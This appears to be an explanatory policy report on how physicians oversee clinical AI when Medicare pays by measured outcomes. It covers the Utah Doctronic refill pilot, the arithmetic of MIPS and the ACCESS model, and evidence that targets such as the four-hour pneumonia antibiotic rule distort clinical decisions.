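# Physician Oversight of Clinical AI When Care Is Paid and Judged by Measured Outcomes

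## What clinical AI, physician oversight and quality measurement are

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning or language models to inform, make, carry out or document decisions about patients. Machine-learning software derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. A language model is a machine-learning system that reads and produces text. Physician oversight is a physician's responsibility for the care that clinical AI supports, together with the knowledge, time, authority and practical means to change that care. Quality measurement means counting selected steps or results of care, such as how many patients with high blood pressure have it under control, in order to compare clinics, pay them or help them improve.

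Health systems measured care and based payment on the results long before they had clinical AI. Clinics now often use AI while being paid this way. A payer sets a target, software helps reach it, and a physician remains responsible for the patient.

### What clinical AI does in 2026

In decision support, the software offers a finding or a recommendation and a clinician decides what to do with it. In stroke care, for example, software reads the brain scan, marks a suspected blocked artery and alerts the stroke team, whose doctors decide whether to pull the clot out through a catheter (a thrombectomy). *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), the Digital Medicine Society's evidence review for a meeting of the American Medical Association, reports that the thrombectomy rate doubled across 26 hospitals of Britain's National Health Service that used such software.

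A pilot in Utah goes further by having AI deliver the care while physicians supervise. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service. The patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, answers a few questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Utah waived its requirements for the company under a scheme for testing new technology. In the first phase, the software recommends whether to renew and Doctronic's physicians check the recommendation. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* quotes Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of the company, as saying that doctors are in the loop, "but the AI is still doing all the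 work".

Some software acts on a patient's case without a clinician reviewing its output. In autonomous eye screening, a camera in an ordinary clinic photographs the retina, and the software determines whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. The Digital Medicine Society puts the sensitivity of such tools above 90%, meaning they detect more than nine in ten people who have diabetic eye disease.

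Documentation matters a great deal for measurement. Ambient documentation tools listen to the consultation and draft the note. The Digital Medicine Society reports that in pilots these tools cut clinicians' documentation time by 31 to 47%. They can also put factual errors into the record, so clinicians have to proofread the note instead of writing it.

Good results in one place often don't carry over to another. According to the same review, roughly 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach sustained use, usually because the software fits badly with a clinic's routines, data or staff, less often because the model is weak. The review also reports that many systems in the published studies no longer resemble those in use, so its figures may describe the recent past better than the present.

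### Three levels of physician oversight

"Human in the loop" is the usual term for requiring a person to review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. This is only one of the levels at which a physician can oversee software. The term describes the person's place in the workflow and, as the Digital Medicine Society points out, does not guarantee that the person can supervise well.

A hypothetical patient shows how the levels differ. She is 78 and takes two medicines for high blood pressure. Her last reading was 148/82 (the pressure when the heart beats and when it rests, in millimetres of mercury), against a clinic target of below 140/90. The software that manages her treatment proposes a higher dose to bring her under the target. She has also mentioned in her chat with the software that she gets dizzy when she stands and fell last month.

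If a physician reviews each output, the physician sees the proposal before it goes to the pharmacy. The physician can read the chat, connect the dizziness with the fall, call her and leave the dose unchanged. But this requires a physician to review every decision, including the many where the software is right.

Suppose instead that the physician supervises a group of 1,500 patients. The software now changes doses by itself within agreed limits, and the physician sees a summary of the group, a sample of cases and any patient an alert rule flags. If the rule flags only upper readings above 180 or below 100, it misses her, and a 10% sample gives only a one in ten chance that anybody reads her chat. But the summary would make it easier to notice forty falls in three months among patients whose doses the software had raised, although each fall alone might look like bad luck.

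Governing the system means deciding which drugs the software may change, what information it must have, which answers must send a case to a doctor, and when to switch it off. A physician on the governing committee never meets the woman, but a rule that any reported fall blocks a dose increase would protect her even on a day when no physician looked at her case.

Utah's pilot is designed to move through these levels. According to Nonalgorithmic, physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any order is sent, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The software then works alone and involves a clinician only when its rules require it. HLTH (2026), writing soon after the launch, instead described the later phases as a 10% sample and then random audits. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that in July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every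 refill order.

The loudest dispute in Utah is about governance. Five AI specialists oversee the programme, none of them a doctor, and the head of the state's medical licensing board told Perrone that he and his colleagues learned of it from the news. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for an immediate suspension. It argued that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, so a refill is also a chance for a doctor to reconsider the treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses the narrower question of whether the software should be required to see the patient's existing medical record. It compares the benefits of access with the information that clinicians across the country routinely have when they renew a prescription. That seems the right comparison, because most patients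 would otherwise get an ordinary refill, not an ideal one.

The Digital Medicine Society notes that legal and professional standards still hold physicians responsible for decisions that AI informs. As physicians review less of this care, one who supervises 1,500 patients may have to answer for a dose change that no physician saw.

### How a quality measure works

Much of the vocabulary of quality measurement comes from Avedis Donabedian, a physician at the University of Michigan who in 1966 sorted the evidence about quality of care into structure, process and outcome. Structure is what a clinic has, such as staff, equipment and an electronic record. Process is what its clinicians do, and a process measure records whether a step of care took place, such as giving a patient antibiotics on time. An outcome measure records a result in the patient, such as survival or controlled blood pressure.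 Good structure makes good process more likely, and good process makes a good outcome more likely, but neither guarantees the next.

Clinicians largely control process, so it is fair to hold them accountable for it, but a completed step helps only if it suits the patient. Patients care about outcomes, but these also depend on age, income, other illnesses and luck, and some appear years after the care. Blood pressure is an intermediate measure. It is a result in the patient, but it matters to them because a lower reading usually makes a stroke less likely.

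Patients are the best source of information about their own pain, mood and mobility, and often the only one. Patient-reported outcome measures turn answers to a standard questionnaire into a score that clinics can track over time. According to MDinteractive, a company that helps clinicians submit quality data, clinicians in Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, will be able to report five new patient-reported measures from 2027. These cover physical function in patients with neck, back, arm, leg and knee problems.

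Most measures are fractions. The denominator is the group of patients to whom the measure applies, the numerator is the number who met the standard, and exclusions take out patients for whom the standard would make little sense. One widely used US measure covers people aged 18 to 85 with a diagnosis of high blood pressure and counts those whose latest reading of the year was below 140/90. Its exclusions include dialysis, pregnancy and hospice care. Take a clinic with 500 patients in the age range who have the diagnosis. Forty of them meet an exclusion, and 322 of the rest have a latest reading below the limit:

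rate = 322 / (500 − 40) = 322 / 460 = 70%

The 78-year-old woman, at 148/82, is one of the 138 who fail. A man whose upper reading fell from 200 to 145 also fails, although he has probably gained more than a man who passed by going from 141 to 139. A patient with no reading that year fails too.

The clinic can raise its rate by treating more patients successfully, but it can also do so without changing anyone's treatment. If 20 of the patients counted as failures had no reading on file, and a nurse measures them and finds them all under the limit, the rate becomes 342/460, or 74%. If the clinic instead finds a valid exclusion for 20 of the failures, the rate becomes 322/440, or 73%. Some schemes, including England's, also permit exception reporting, which lets a clinician remove a patient from the measure for a recorded clinical reason.

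When some providers treat sicker patients than others, comparing them requires risk adjustment. This uses a statistical model to estimate, from each patient's age, diagnoses and other recorded facts, what result an average provider would have had with the same patients. Suppose hospital A has 30 deaths among 1,000 patients where the model predicts 40, and hospital B has 20 deaths among 1,000 where the model predicts 16. B has the lower death rate, 2% against 3%. But the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 30/40 = 0.75 for A and 20/16 = 1.25 for B, so A did better with the patients it had. The model can adjust only for what the record contains, so if B's doctors did not record how ill their patients were, B looks worse than it is.

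### How reporting becomes money

Quality reporting is the required submission of measures to a payer or regulator, which often publishes them or ties payment to them. For individual clinicians in the United States, the main example is the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS). The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, uses MIPS to raise or lower what it pays them.

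A MIPS score runs from 0 to 100 and combines four categories. For care in 2027, quality measures count for 30%, cost for 30%, the use of electronic records and data exchange for 25%, and "improvement activities" for 15%, according to the Healthcare Financial Management Association's summary, *Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule for 2027* (2026). A clinician who earns 60% of the points for quality and for cost, and all the points in the other two categories, scores 18 + 18 + 25 + 15 = 76. The threshold for avoiding a penalty is 75, so a clinician can avoid one with only 60% of the quality points.

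The money follows two years after the care. CMS's *2026 MIPS Payment Adjustment User Guide* sets out how scores for 2024 changed payments in 2026:

| Final score for 2024 | Change to Medicare payments in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 18.75 | −9% |
| 18.76 to 74.99 | between −9% and 0%, on a sliding scale |
| 75 | none |
| 75.01 to 100 | an increase, scaled to the money available |

By law, the penalties must fund the bonuses, and most clinicians pass, so there is little money for bonuses. Healthmonix's *2024 MIPS performance results and 2026 payment adjustments* reports a median score of 84 for 2024 and a maximum bonus of 1.05% for 2026, the lowest maximum in the programme's history. For a practice that receives $400,000 a year from Medicare for the relevant services, a perfect score earned $4,200, while a score of 18 cost $36,000. MIPS gives such a practice a strong reason to report competently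 and stay above 75, but hardly any reason to score higher.

CMS is winding down the original form of MIPS, though the programme itself will continue. In the physician fee rule of 4 November 2026, CMS made 2030 the last year of care that clinicians can report through "traditional" MIPS, in which they choose six quality measures from a long general list. In July it had proposed to stop two years earlier. From 2031, clinicians who stay in MIPS must generally report through MIPS Value Pathways, which are smaller sets of measures for one specialty or condition, although those in certain alternative payment models have a separate route.

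The rule also changes what clinicians must report. Until now they had to report at least one outcome measure, or another high-priority measure if no outcome measure applied. From 2027 they must instead report one of 77 "core measures", unless they work in a small practice or attest that none applies, according to MDinteractive. A new improvement activity gives clinicians credit for using AI to improve patient care. Other parts of CMS are moving closer to payment for results. ACCESS, a ten-year model that began in July 2026, pays the full amount for technology-supported chronic care only if enough patients reach their targets.

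### Where measurement meets AI

Regulators and companies use measures to judge the software. In the first five months of the Utah pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, or about 66 of every 100 cases, Fierce Healthcare reported. Doctronic has cited 97% agreement and no adverse events. Data that it gave the state, and that journalists later obtained, show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September, according to Nonalgorithmic. Apart from Doctronic's report of no adverse events, all these figures count agreement or completed requests, and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. None of the figures shows whether the patients' blood pressure was under control.

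Clinics also use AI to meet quality measures. Software can search the records for everyone with blood pressure above 140/90, message them, propose doses and repeat the cycle until the readings fall. This helps patients whom a busy clinic would have forgotten. But the software also keeps proposing a higher dose for the woman who fell, even though a systolic pressure of 148 may be safer for her.

AI also writes the records that supply data for quality measures. If a documentation tool records a husband's dialysis as the patient's own treatment, the error can remove her from a measure's denominator. If the tool captures more diagnoses than a hurried doctor would have typed, the record may well be more accurate, but the risk model will predict more deaths, and the hospital's ratio of actual to predicted deaths will improve even though no patient has fared better. When one company's software treats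 the patient, writes the note and supplies the reading, the measure is no longer an independent check on that software.

Suppose the woman's physician concludes that her dose should stay as it is. The physician must then override the software and accept a failure on the measure, because the patient meets none of the exclusions. One such decision lowers the score of the clinic with 460 eligible patients by about a fifth of a percentage point. Thirty would lower it by six and a half points, which could decide whether a clinic reaches its target. For every combination of payment, software and supervision, the question is whether a physician can still depart from the target, or from the AI, when the patient needs it.

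## How Medicare pays for measured outcomes in AI-supported care

Under ACCESS, an organisation earns a fixed yearly sum for managing a patient's chronic condition, and CMS holds back half of Medicare's share until it knows how many of the organisation's patients have improved. The organisation largely decides how to provide the care, and can use doctors, nurses, an app, AI or any mix that the law allows. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* sets out the rules, and its *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the rates and targets for July 2026 to the end of 2027.

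### Why CMS wants to pay for results

Medicare usually pays a fee for each service, such as a visit or a test. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, objected that "when we pay for activity instead of outcomes, we get more activity" (Payerchin, 2026, *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*).

AI strengthens the objection to paying a fee for each service. A doctor can see only so many patients in a day, which limits how much Medicare spends on visit fees. Software can check on a patient every hour at almost no extra expense, so a fee per check could cost Medicare a great deal without making anyone healthier. CMS gives this as one reason for not extending the existing fees to digital care. It also says that Medicare approves new billable activities through a slow central process, and that billing codes written for separate services poorly suit continuous remote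 care.

CMS could instead have left the matter to the large organisations that already answer for the total cost of a patient's care, but these often pick a single digital company for each condition and struggle to tell which company's service produced a saving. Abe Sutton, who directs CMS's Innovation Center, and Jacob Shiff, its chief AI and technology officer, make the case for ACCESS in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments* (2025). They argue that a fixed payment tied to results leaves clinicians free to adopt whatever technology improves health.

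Sutton also gave an example of the care he has in mind, according to Payerchin. During a remote wellness check, a Medicare patient in her 70s mentioned that she had not measured her blood pressure that morning. She measured it during the call, and the reading set off an alert to her nurses, who restarted her blood pressure medicine and followed up until the pressure was normal. Medicare pays fees for remote monitoring whether or not the patient's blood pressure comes down.

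This is a good argument against paying for software per activity, but it doesn't show which results to pay for or how many patients must achieve them. A physician's freedom to depart from a target depends heavily on both.

### Who takes part

An organisation can join if it is enrolled in Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services, and can bill under the physician fee schedule. Laboratories and equipment suppliers cannot join. CMS expects two styles of care. In one, clinicians treat patients using tools such as video visits, monitors and AI. In the other, software delivers the treatment while a clinician oversees it.

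Payerchin reports that CMS accepted 160 organisations for the launch, including virtual clinics, wearable device makers and app developers. Private payers that cover 165 million people have pledged to adopt similar payments. PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in post-acute and long-term care, noted in April that most of the organisations accepted by then had not served Medicare patients before. A company that built its software for office workers in their forties may now be caring for a 78-year-old who takes several medicines and has recently fallen.

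Patients enrol voluntarily, with or without a referral, and may leave or switch after 90 days. They join one of four tracks:

| Track | Who qualifies | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with high blood pressure, or with at least two of: abnormal cholesterol or other blood fats, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with diabetes, moderate chronic kidney disease or artery disease | $420 | $210 |
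| Musculoskeletal | People with bone, joint or muscle pain that has lasted over three months | $180 | none |
| Behavioural health | People with depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

The amounts include the 20% that the patient would normally owe, which an organisation may waive for all its patients. They do not cover medicines or laboratory tests. According to the American Medical Association's *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*, organisations cannot also bill Medicare for individual visits, tests or procedures.

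CMS will double the number of ACCESS tracks from spring 2027, adding heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and tobacco cessation (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). It will also extend the payment period for musculoskeletal conditions. Heart failure will probably be harder to supervise than high blood pressure, because a patient who seems stable can need hospital care within days.

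### From the first reading to the last

An organisation has 60 days from a patient's enrolment to send CMS a valid starting value, or baseline, for every measure in the track. If it misses the deadline, CMS removes the patient. Blood pressure must come from an upper-arm cuff that transmits time-stamped readings. Nobody may type the values in, and each submission must average at least three readings. Patients can report their own weight. They report pain and mood on standard questionnaires, which the organisation may not reword.

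Patients can meet most measures either by reaching a fixed level, which CMS calls control, or by improving by a minimum amount from their baseline. For blood pressure, the systolic (upper) reading must end below 130 or at least 15 points lower than it began. The Request for Applications used a 10-point fall as an example, but CMS later chose 15. In the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track, patients must also either finish with a body mass index below 30 and a weight gain of no more than 5%, or lose 5% of their weight. Those with prediabetes must keep HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, below 6.5%. Those with abnormal blood fats must bring LDL cholesterol below 100 mg/dL or lower it by 30.

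In the behavioural health track, a patient who scores at least 10 points on the standard depression questionnaire at the start must lower that score by 5 points. A patient with low back pain must improve by 8 points on a 100-point disability scale.

Measuring change from each patient's baseline corrects one unfairness in the usual blood pressure measure. The man whose reading fell from 200 to 145 failed that measure but would succeed in ACCESS, while the man who went from 141 to 139 would now fail. CMS chose relative targets partly so that organisations would have less reason to avoid patients who start far from control.

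For the 78-year-old woman with a reading of 148, however, the ACCESS target is 133 or lower, which is stricter than her clinic's. Each new year starts from a new baseline, so if she met that target and stayed for a second year, the organisation would have to bring her reading below 130 for half the payment.

After the baseline, the organisation reports some measures every quarter, including blood pressure and weight. CMS does not base payment on these values, but it does consider late or missing reports. In the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks, the organisation can submit the final result any time from day 275 to day 425. If the patient meets the targets on an early submission and then gets worse, the result still counts as a success, although CMS may use the later readings in audits. It seems, then, that an organisation that sees a patient's cuff readings every day could wait for a good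 week before submitting.

### The payment formula

In the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track, Medicare's share of the $360 is 80%, or $288. CMS pays it at $24 a month for six months, which comes to $144, and withholds the other $144. Twice a year it takes all the patients whose 12 months ended in the previous half-year and works out the organisation's attainment rate:

attainment rate = patients who met all their targets and reporting requirements / all patients enrolled for that period, except those who moved away or became ineligible

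CMS compares this with a threshold, which it has set at 50% for every organisation until the end of 2027:

share of full payment = attainment rate / 50%, with a minimum of 50% and a maximum of 100%

If 40% of patients succeed, the organisation earns 40/50, or 80%, of the full amount. It already has 50%, so CMS releases another 30%. (CMS can also make a deduction when too many patients get certain services elsewhere, but it applies only the larger of the two deductions.)

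Take a panel of 100 patients and call the full payment for each of them P:

| Patients who have met all their targets | Total payment | What one more success adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24 | 50P | nothing |
| 25 to 49 | 2P for each success | 2P |
| 50 to 100 | 100P | nothing |

In the middle range, each additional success raises the attainment rate by one percentage point, which is a fiftieth of the threshold. It therefore adds a fiftieth of 100P, or 2P, to the payment. If P is $288, that is $576. An organisation with 20 successes receives $14,400 in total, one with 40 receives $23,040, and one with either 50 or 90 receives $28,800.

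The flat stretches may weaken the incentive to improve less than they appear to. CMS can expel an organisation whose results are too poor, so one with 15 successes still has good reason to improve. An organisation also cannot know in advance how many patients will succeed. If each of its 100 patients independently has a 55% chance, there is still about a 13% chance that fewer than 50 will succeed, so a prudent organisation will aim some way above the threshold. But one that already expects 75 successes earns nothing more by working for a 76th.

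CMS also says on its page about the model that the threshold will rise with each year an organisation takes part, although current payment rules keep it at 50% through 2027. At a threshold of 70%, every success between 35 and 70 would be worth about 1.4P. Organisations would have a reason to help more of their patients, but their payment would fall after fewer failures, including those a physician had chosen for good medical reasons.

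### Why every target counts

A patient counts as a success only if he or she meets every target that applies. CMS gives no credit for three out of four. Suppose an organisation is good at its work, and 80% of its patients meet each of four targets. If the targets are independent of one another, the share who meet all four is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

So only 41% of patients succeed, and the organisation earns 82% of the full payment. For 50% to succeed, about 84% of patients would need to meet each target.

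Assuming independence simplifies the calculation, but real patients won't fit that assumption exactly. Someone who remembers to take a blood pressure tablet probably also remembers the cholesterol tablet, which would raise the share of patients who meet every target above 41%. That share would be 80% if the same 80 patients met every target, and only 20% if no patient missed more than one.

Many patients, though, don't have to work toward all four targets. In the early track, someone with neither prediabetes nor abnormal blood fats passes those two measures as soon as the organisation submits a baseline test, leaving only blood pressure and weight. With the same 80% success on each, 64% of such patients would meet both, well above the threshold. CMS pays $360 per patient, whether the patient has two targets left to meet or all four.

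### Which patients this favours

An organisation that wanted to earn the most for the least work would therefore look for patients who have few conditions and are likely to stay and keep sending readings. Patients who leave by choice or stop responding remain in the calculation, and they count as failures if they have no final result. This gives organisations a reason to keep patients engaged, but also to advertise to people who are comfortable with apps and connected devices.

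Referrals can also increase an organisation's payment. An organisation ordinarily gets only the lower, later-year payment for a patient whose measures are all at target from the start. In the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks, however, CMS pays the full first-year rate if another clinician referred the patient, even though the organisation only has to keep the measures at target.

The formula can also influence which patients get the most effort during the year. For example, with a month left, one patient may have gone from 142 to 131 and another from 190 to 184. The second is in much greater danger, but the first needs to drop only two more points, so focusing on the first is more likely to raise the attainment rate. A relative target gives the second patient some chance of success, since he needs to reach 175 rather than 129.

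CMS does not allow an organisation to drop a patient because the results are bad. The organisation can end an enrolment only in limited circumstances, such as when the patient moves out of its area, loses eligibility or cannot be reached. CMS also guards against the enrolment of people whose blood pressure is high only because clinic visits make them nervous. If home readings show that such a person is healthy and nothing else qualifies them, the organisation may keep up to two months of payments if it reports the readings, but CMS takes back all the payments if it hides them.

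CMS plans a public directory of each organisation's risk-adjusted results. This could give an organisation with 75 successes a reason to achieve more, even though the payment formula does not require it. But according to the American Medical Association, the results will not appear until winter 2028.

CMS has also committed to searching insurance claims and the clinical data that organisations submit for patterns that suggest excessive treatment, and it can remove an organisation that persists. But the Request for Applications does not define "excessive", and the blood pressure target has no lower limit, so a patient at 98 counts as a success just like one at 128. Claims would show a broken hip, but probably not that a patient feels dizzy when she stands up, unless she saw a doctor about it.

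The last restraint is a list of clinical exclusions that keep some patients out of a track. The two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks exclude people with conditions including severe heart failure, advanced kidney disease and moderate to severe dementia, as well as anyone in hospice or palliative care. They exclude frail patients only if they are 81 or older. The musculoskeletal track also excludes people at high risk of falling, but the tracks that treat blood pressure do not, even though lowering blood pressure too far can cause a fall.

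So the 78-year-old woman who fell last month could enrol. An organisation can propose further exclusions when it applies, and CMS might approve one for people like her. Without one, a physician who decides to leave her at 148 cannot remove her from the calculation, because the payment rules remove only patients who move away or become ineligible during the year.

The 50% threshold is probably her best protection. In an organisation with 60 successes among 100 patients, the physician can leave her dose unchanged without anyone losing money. In one with 45 successes, the same decision gives up $576, twice what Medicare pays for a full year of her care. The pressure on a physician's judgement will therefore differ a great deal between organisations, even those with the same rules and software, and will be greatest at those struggling to reach 50%.

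### What oversight the rules require

Each organisation must appoint one physician as its Medical Director, a role that CMS elsewhere calls Clinical Director. This person must be enrolled in Medicare and may be an employee or a contractor. CMS adapted the duties from its rules for hospices and dialysis centres. The Medical Director

- helps to write the clinical policies, then reviews and approves them, including a safety plan for reporting problems and passing patients on to more intensive care
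- makes sure that staff follow those policies
- monitors patients' results, checks that the reported data are reasonable and guides any correction
- ensures that the organisation obeys federal and state law, including the rules on licences and privacy.

These are duties to govern the system and to supervise patients as a group. The Request for Applications does not require a clinician to review each AI decision, before or after it takes effect. CMS does not limit how many patients one Medical Director may answer for, or set a minimum number of hours. Organisations must engage patients, but CMS does not prescribe a particular kind of contact, and periodic check-ins can be enough if that is clinically appropriate. In the application form, an organisation describes its technology, including any AI-enabled medical devices, in no more than 1,000 characters.

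The Medical Director also has a conflict of interest, because the physician who checks the outcome data works for the organisation whose payment depends on them. CMS can audit the values and demand device logs, which should deter fabrication, but outsiders would find it harder to detect a safety policy that is slightly too lenient about dizziness.

Other laws close part of the gap. All clinicians who provide or supervise the care must be licensed and act within the limits of their licence. Software that counts as a medical device must meet Food and Drug Administration requirements, unless the agency has chosen not to enforce them for that kind of product. In most places, a licensed prescriber would still have to authorise the woman's higher dose. But the prescriber can do that after reviewing her history for ten minutes or after looking at a list of proposals for five seconds, and the ACCESS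 rules do not distinguish between the two.

The size of the payment makes it more likely that physicians will review the software's proposals only briefly. Suppose that a physician's time costs an organisation $150 an hour and that the software proposes one change per patient each week. Spending two minutes on each proposal would take 104 minutes a year and cost $260 per patient. The payment is at most $360, and it must also cover the cuff, the software and everybody else's work. Reviewing one proposal a month would cost $60. In the behavioural health track, weekly reviews would cost more than the full payment of $180. These costs are hypothetical, but they suggest that few organisations can afford to have a physician review every proposal closely. CMS intended some of this pressure to economise. Sutton said that the rates require efficient use of technology, according to Payerchin.

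### How CMS will test the model

CMS will evaluate ACCESS with a randomised trial. When an organisation checks whether a person is eligible, CMS's system randomly assigns that person to a group. In the first year, nine in ten people may enrol, and one in ten goes into a comparison group. People in the comparison group cannot join the track for 12 months but keep all their usual Medicare benefits. The organisation must explain this to each person before it runs the check.

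Random assignment matters because people who sign up for a blood pressure app are probably more motivated than those who don't, and might have improved anyway. Here both groups contain people who wanted to join. An independent evaluator will use insurance claims, surveys and other data to compare the groups' costs, use of services, quality of care and health.

The uneven split makes the comparison less precise. Precision depends on the product of the two groups' shares, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 here and would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with equal groups. CMS therefore needs about 2.8 times as many people to measure an effect equally well, but far fewer people have to wait. That seems reasonable if enrolment is large, and CMS may change the ratio or stop randomising once it has enough data.

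People in the comparison group do not send CMS readings from a connected cuff, so the evaluator may find it hard to compare the groups' blood pressure directly. Claims record strokes, heart attacks and broken hips in both groups, and patients care more about those than about a reading. But these events are rarer, and some of the benefit of lower blood pressure takes years to appear.

The trial compares the chance to join ACCESS with ordinary Medicare. Each organisation decides how closely physicians supervise the software, so the trial does not randomise supervision. If patients in ACCESS do better, the result will support the combination of payment, technology and staff, but it will not show whether more physician review would have prevented some of the remaining harm. The first patients finish their year in July 2027, and organisations have until early September to submit those patients'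 final readings.

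## How measures change clinical decisions

A bonus for one part of a job gives people a reason to spend less time on the rest. In the early 1990s, before health systems paid many doctors by results, economists worked out when such bonuses do more harm than good. A good deal of evidence from medicine has accumulated since then, and it is mixed.

### Two tasks that compete for the same hours

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which should make teachers work harder, but critics feared that they would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed salary can be the better contract even when good measures exist and workers respond strongly to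 money.

Suppose a doctor has ten hours a week for patients with chronic illness. The doctor spends some of that time adjusting medicines to bring blood pressure under a target, and the rest asking about falls, side effects and what the patients want. A payer can easily count only the first kind of work. The two are equally tiring, and the doctor will work all ten hours for a fixed salary. Let the benefit to patients be the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so that neither is worth much alone.

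On the salary, the doctor has no financial reason to favour either task and can split the time evenly, for a benefit of 5 × 5 = 25. The payer then adds a bonus for controlled blood pressure. The doctor works 12 hours, but time spent asking about falls earns no bonus. A doctor who cared only about money would give all 12 hours to blood pressure, for a benefit of 12 × 0 = 0. A more conscientious doctor might give it 10 hours and keep 2 for everything else, for a benefit of 10 × 2 = 20. That is less than before the bonus, although the doctor works longer and scores much better on the measure.

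Real tasks rarely compete so completely. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derived the best bonus for the general case, and if the payer can measure the first task exactly, it reduces to

bonus per hour of measured work = B₁ − k × B₂

The best bonus for an hour of measured work is B₁ − kB₂, where B₁ is the value of one more hour of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more hour of other work, and k is the number of hours of other work that each extra measured hour displaces. Suppose B₁ is $100 and B₂ is $150. If k is 0.4, the best bonus is $40. If k is 0.8, the formula gives −$20, and the payer should offer no bonus. But the two tasks can also help each other, since a blood pressure visit is a chance to ask about falls. If each measured hour adds 0.2 hours of other work, k is −0.2 and the best bonus rises to $130. In this theory, whether to pay for measures depends on k, so a payer would need to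 estimate it.

Goodhart's law describes a related problem, in which the measure itself becomes less informative. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about the money supply, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A clinic's rate of controlled blood pressure may be a fair sign of how carefully it works in general, but it becomes a less reliable one if the clinic learns to repeat only the high readings until one passes. "Ceases" is too strong for most medical measures, because lowering a patient's actual blood pressure still prevents strokes, whatever the clinic's reason for doing so.

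### Antibiotics within four hours

For years, US agencies and professional societies recommended that patients with pneumonia get their first antibiotic within eight hours of reaching hospital. *Antibiotic Timing for CAP* (2004) described a CMS study of more than 18,000 Medicare patients aged 65 or over that supported a shorter limit. In that study, Houck and colleagues found that among patients who had not already taken antibiotics, 11.6% of those treated within four hours died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those treated later. Four hours became the standard, and from 2004 hospitals publicly reported how often they met it.

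Those patients all had a diagnosis of pneumonia, but a doctor in an emergency department may not know whether a breathless 80-year-old has pneumonia, heart failure or a clot in the lung. Robert Wachter, a hospital physician, wrote in the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Door to Antibiotics Time in Pneumonia* (2008) that doctors used to go on investigating until the diagnosis was clear, but now had a strong incentive to give antibiotics before the deadline even if they were unsure. The measure included only patients who left hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia, so it counted a five-hour wait for one of them as a failure but left out patients with heart failure who were given antibiotics they didn't need.

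*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with suspected pneumonia in the first half of 2003, before guidelines recommended giving antibiotics within four hours, with those admitted in the first half of 2005. The share who got antibiotics within four hours rose from 54% to 66%, but the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 76% to 59%. Admissions with suspected pneumonia also grew from 199 to 319. Together, these figures imply that the number of patients who turned out not to have pneumonia rose from about 48 to 131. Patients received more antibiotics on average, and mortality did not change significantly. Doctors also adopted one useful habit more widely, taking blood cultures before giving antibiotics in 70% of cases, up from 47%.

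At another hospital, the four-hour rule seems to have made diagnosis less accurate and treatment hardly any faster. Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, studied 548 patients whom emergency doctors had diagnosed with pneumonia, some under the eight-hour standard and some under the four-hour one. The share who met set criteria for pneumonia at admission fell from 45.9% to 33.8%, according to American Medical News (2008). The average wait for antibiotics, already well under four hours, only fell from 167 minutes to 158.

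Dale Bratzler, medical director of a quality improvement organisation in Oklahoma, objected in American Medical News that one institution could not show a systematic problem across hospitals. National evidence gives his objection some support. Friedberg, Mehrotra and Linder's *Reporting Hospitals’ Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) used a national survey covering 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms. After public reporting began, pneumonia diagnoses went from 10% to 11% of these visits and antibiotic use from 34% to 35%, but neither change was statistically significant. Hospitals with high scores stood out mainly because all their patients, including those without respiratory symptoms, saw a doctor sooner, which is a real improvement.

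These results conflict less than they appear to. The two hospital studies included only patients who already had the diagnosis, so a few more wrong guesses change the percentages a lot. The survey included everyone with a cough or shortness of breath, and it did not check whether the diagnoses were right. It represented about 8 million visits a year, so one percentage point is 80,000 visits, and the survey could easily have missed an effect that harmed thousands of patients. It also left out people who arrived confused or feverish without respiratory symptoms, for whom the pressure to guess may have been worst. Friedberg and colleagues could not tell which hospitals stood to gain money, but they noted that in a separate scheme that paid for antibiotic timing, hospitals with higher scores gave more antibiotics for heart failure and asthma.

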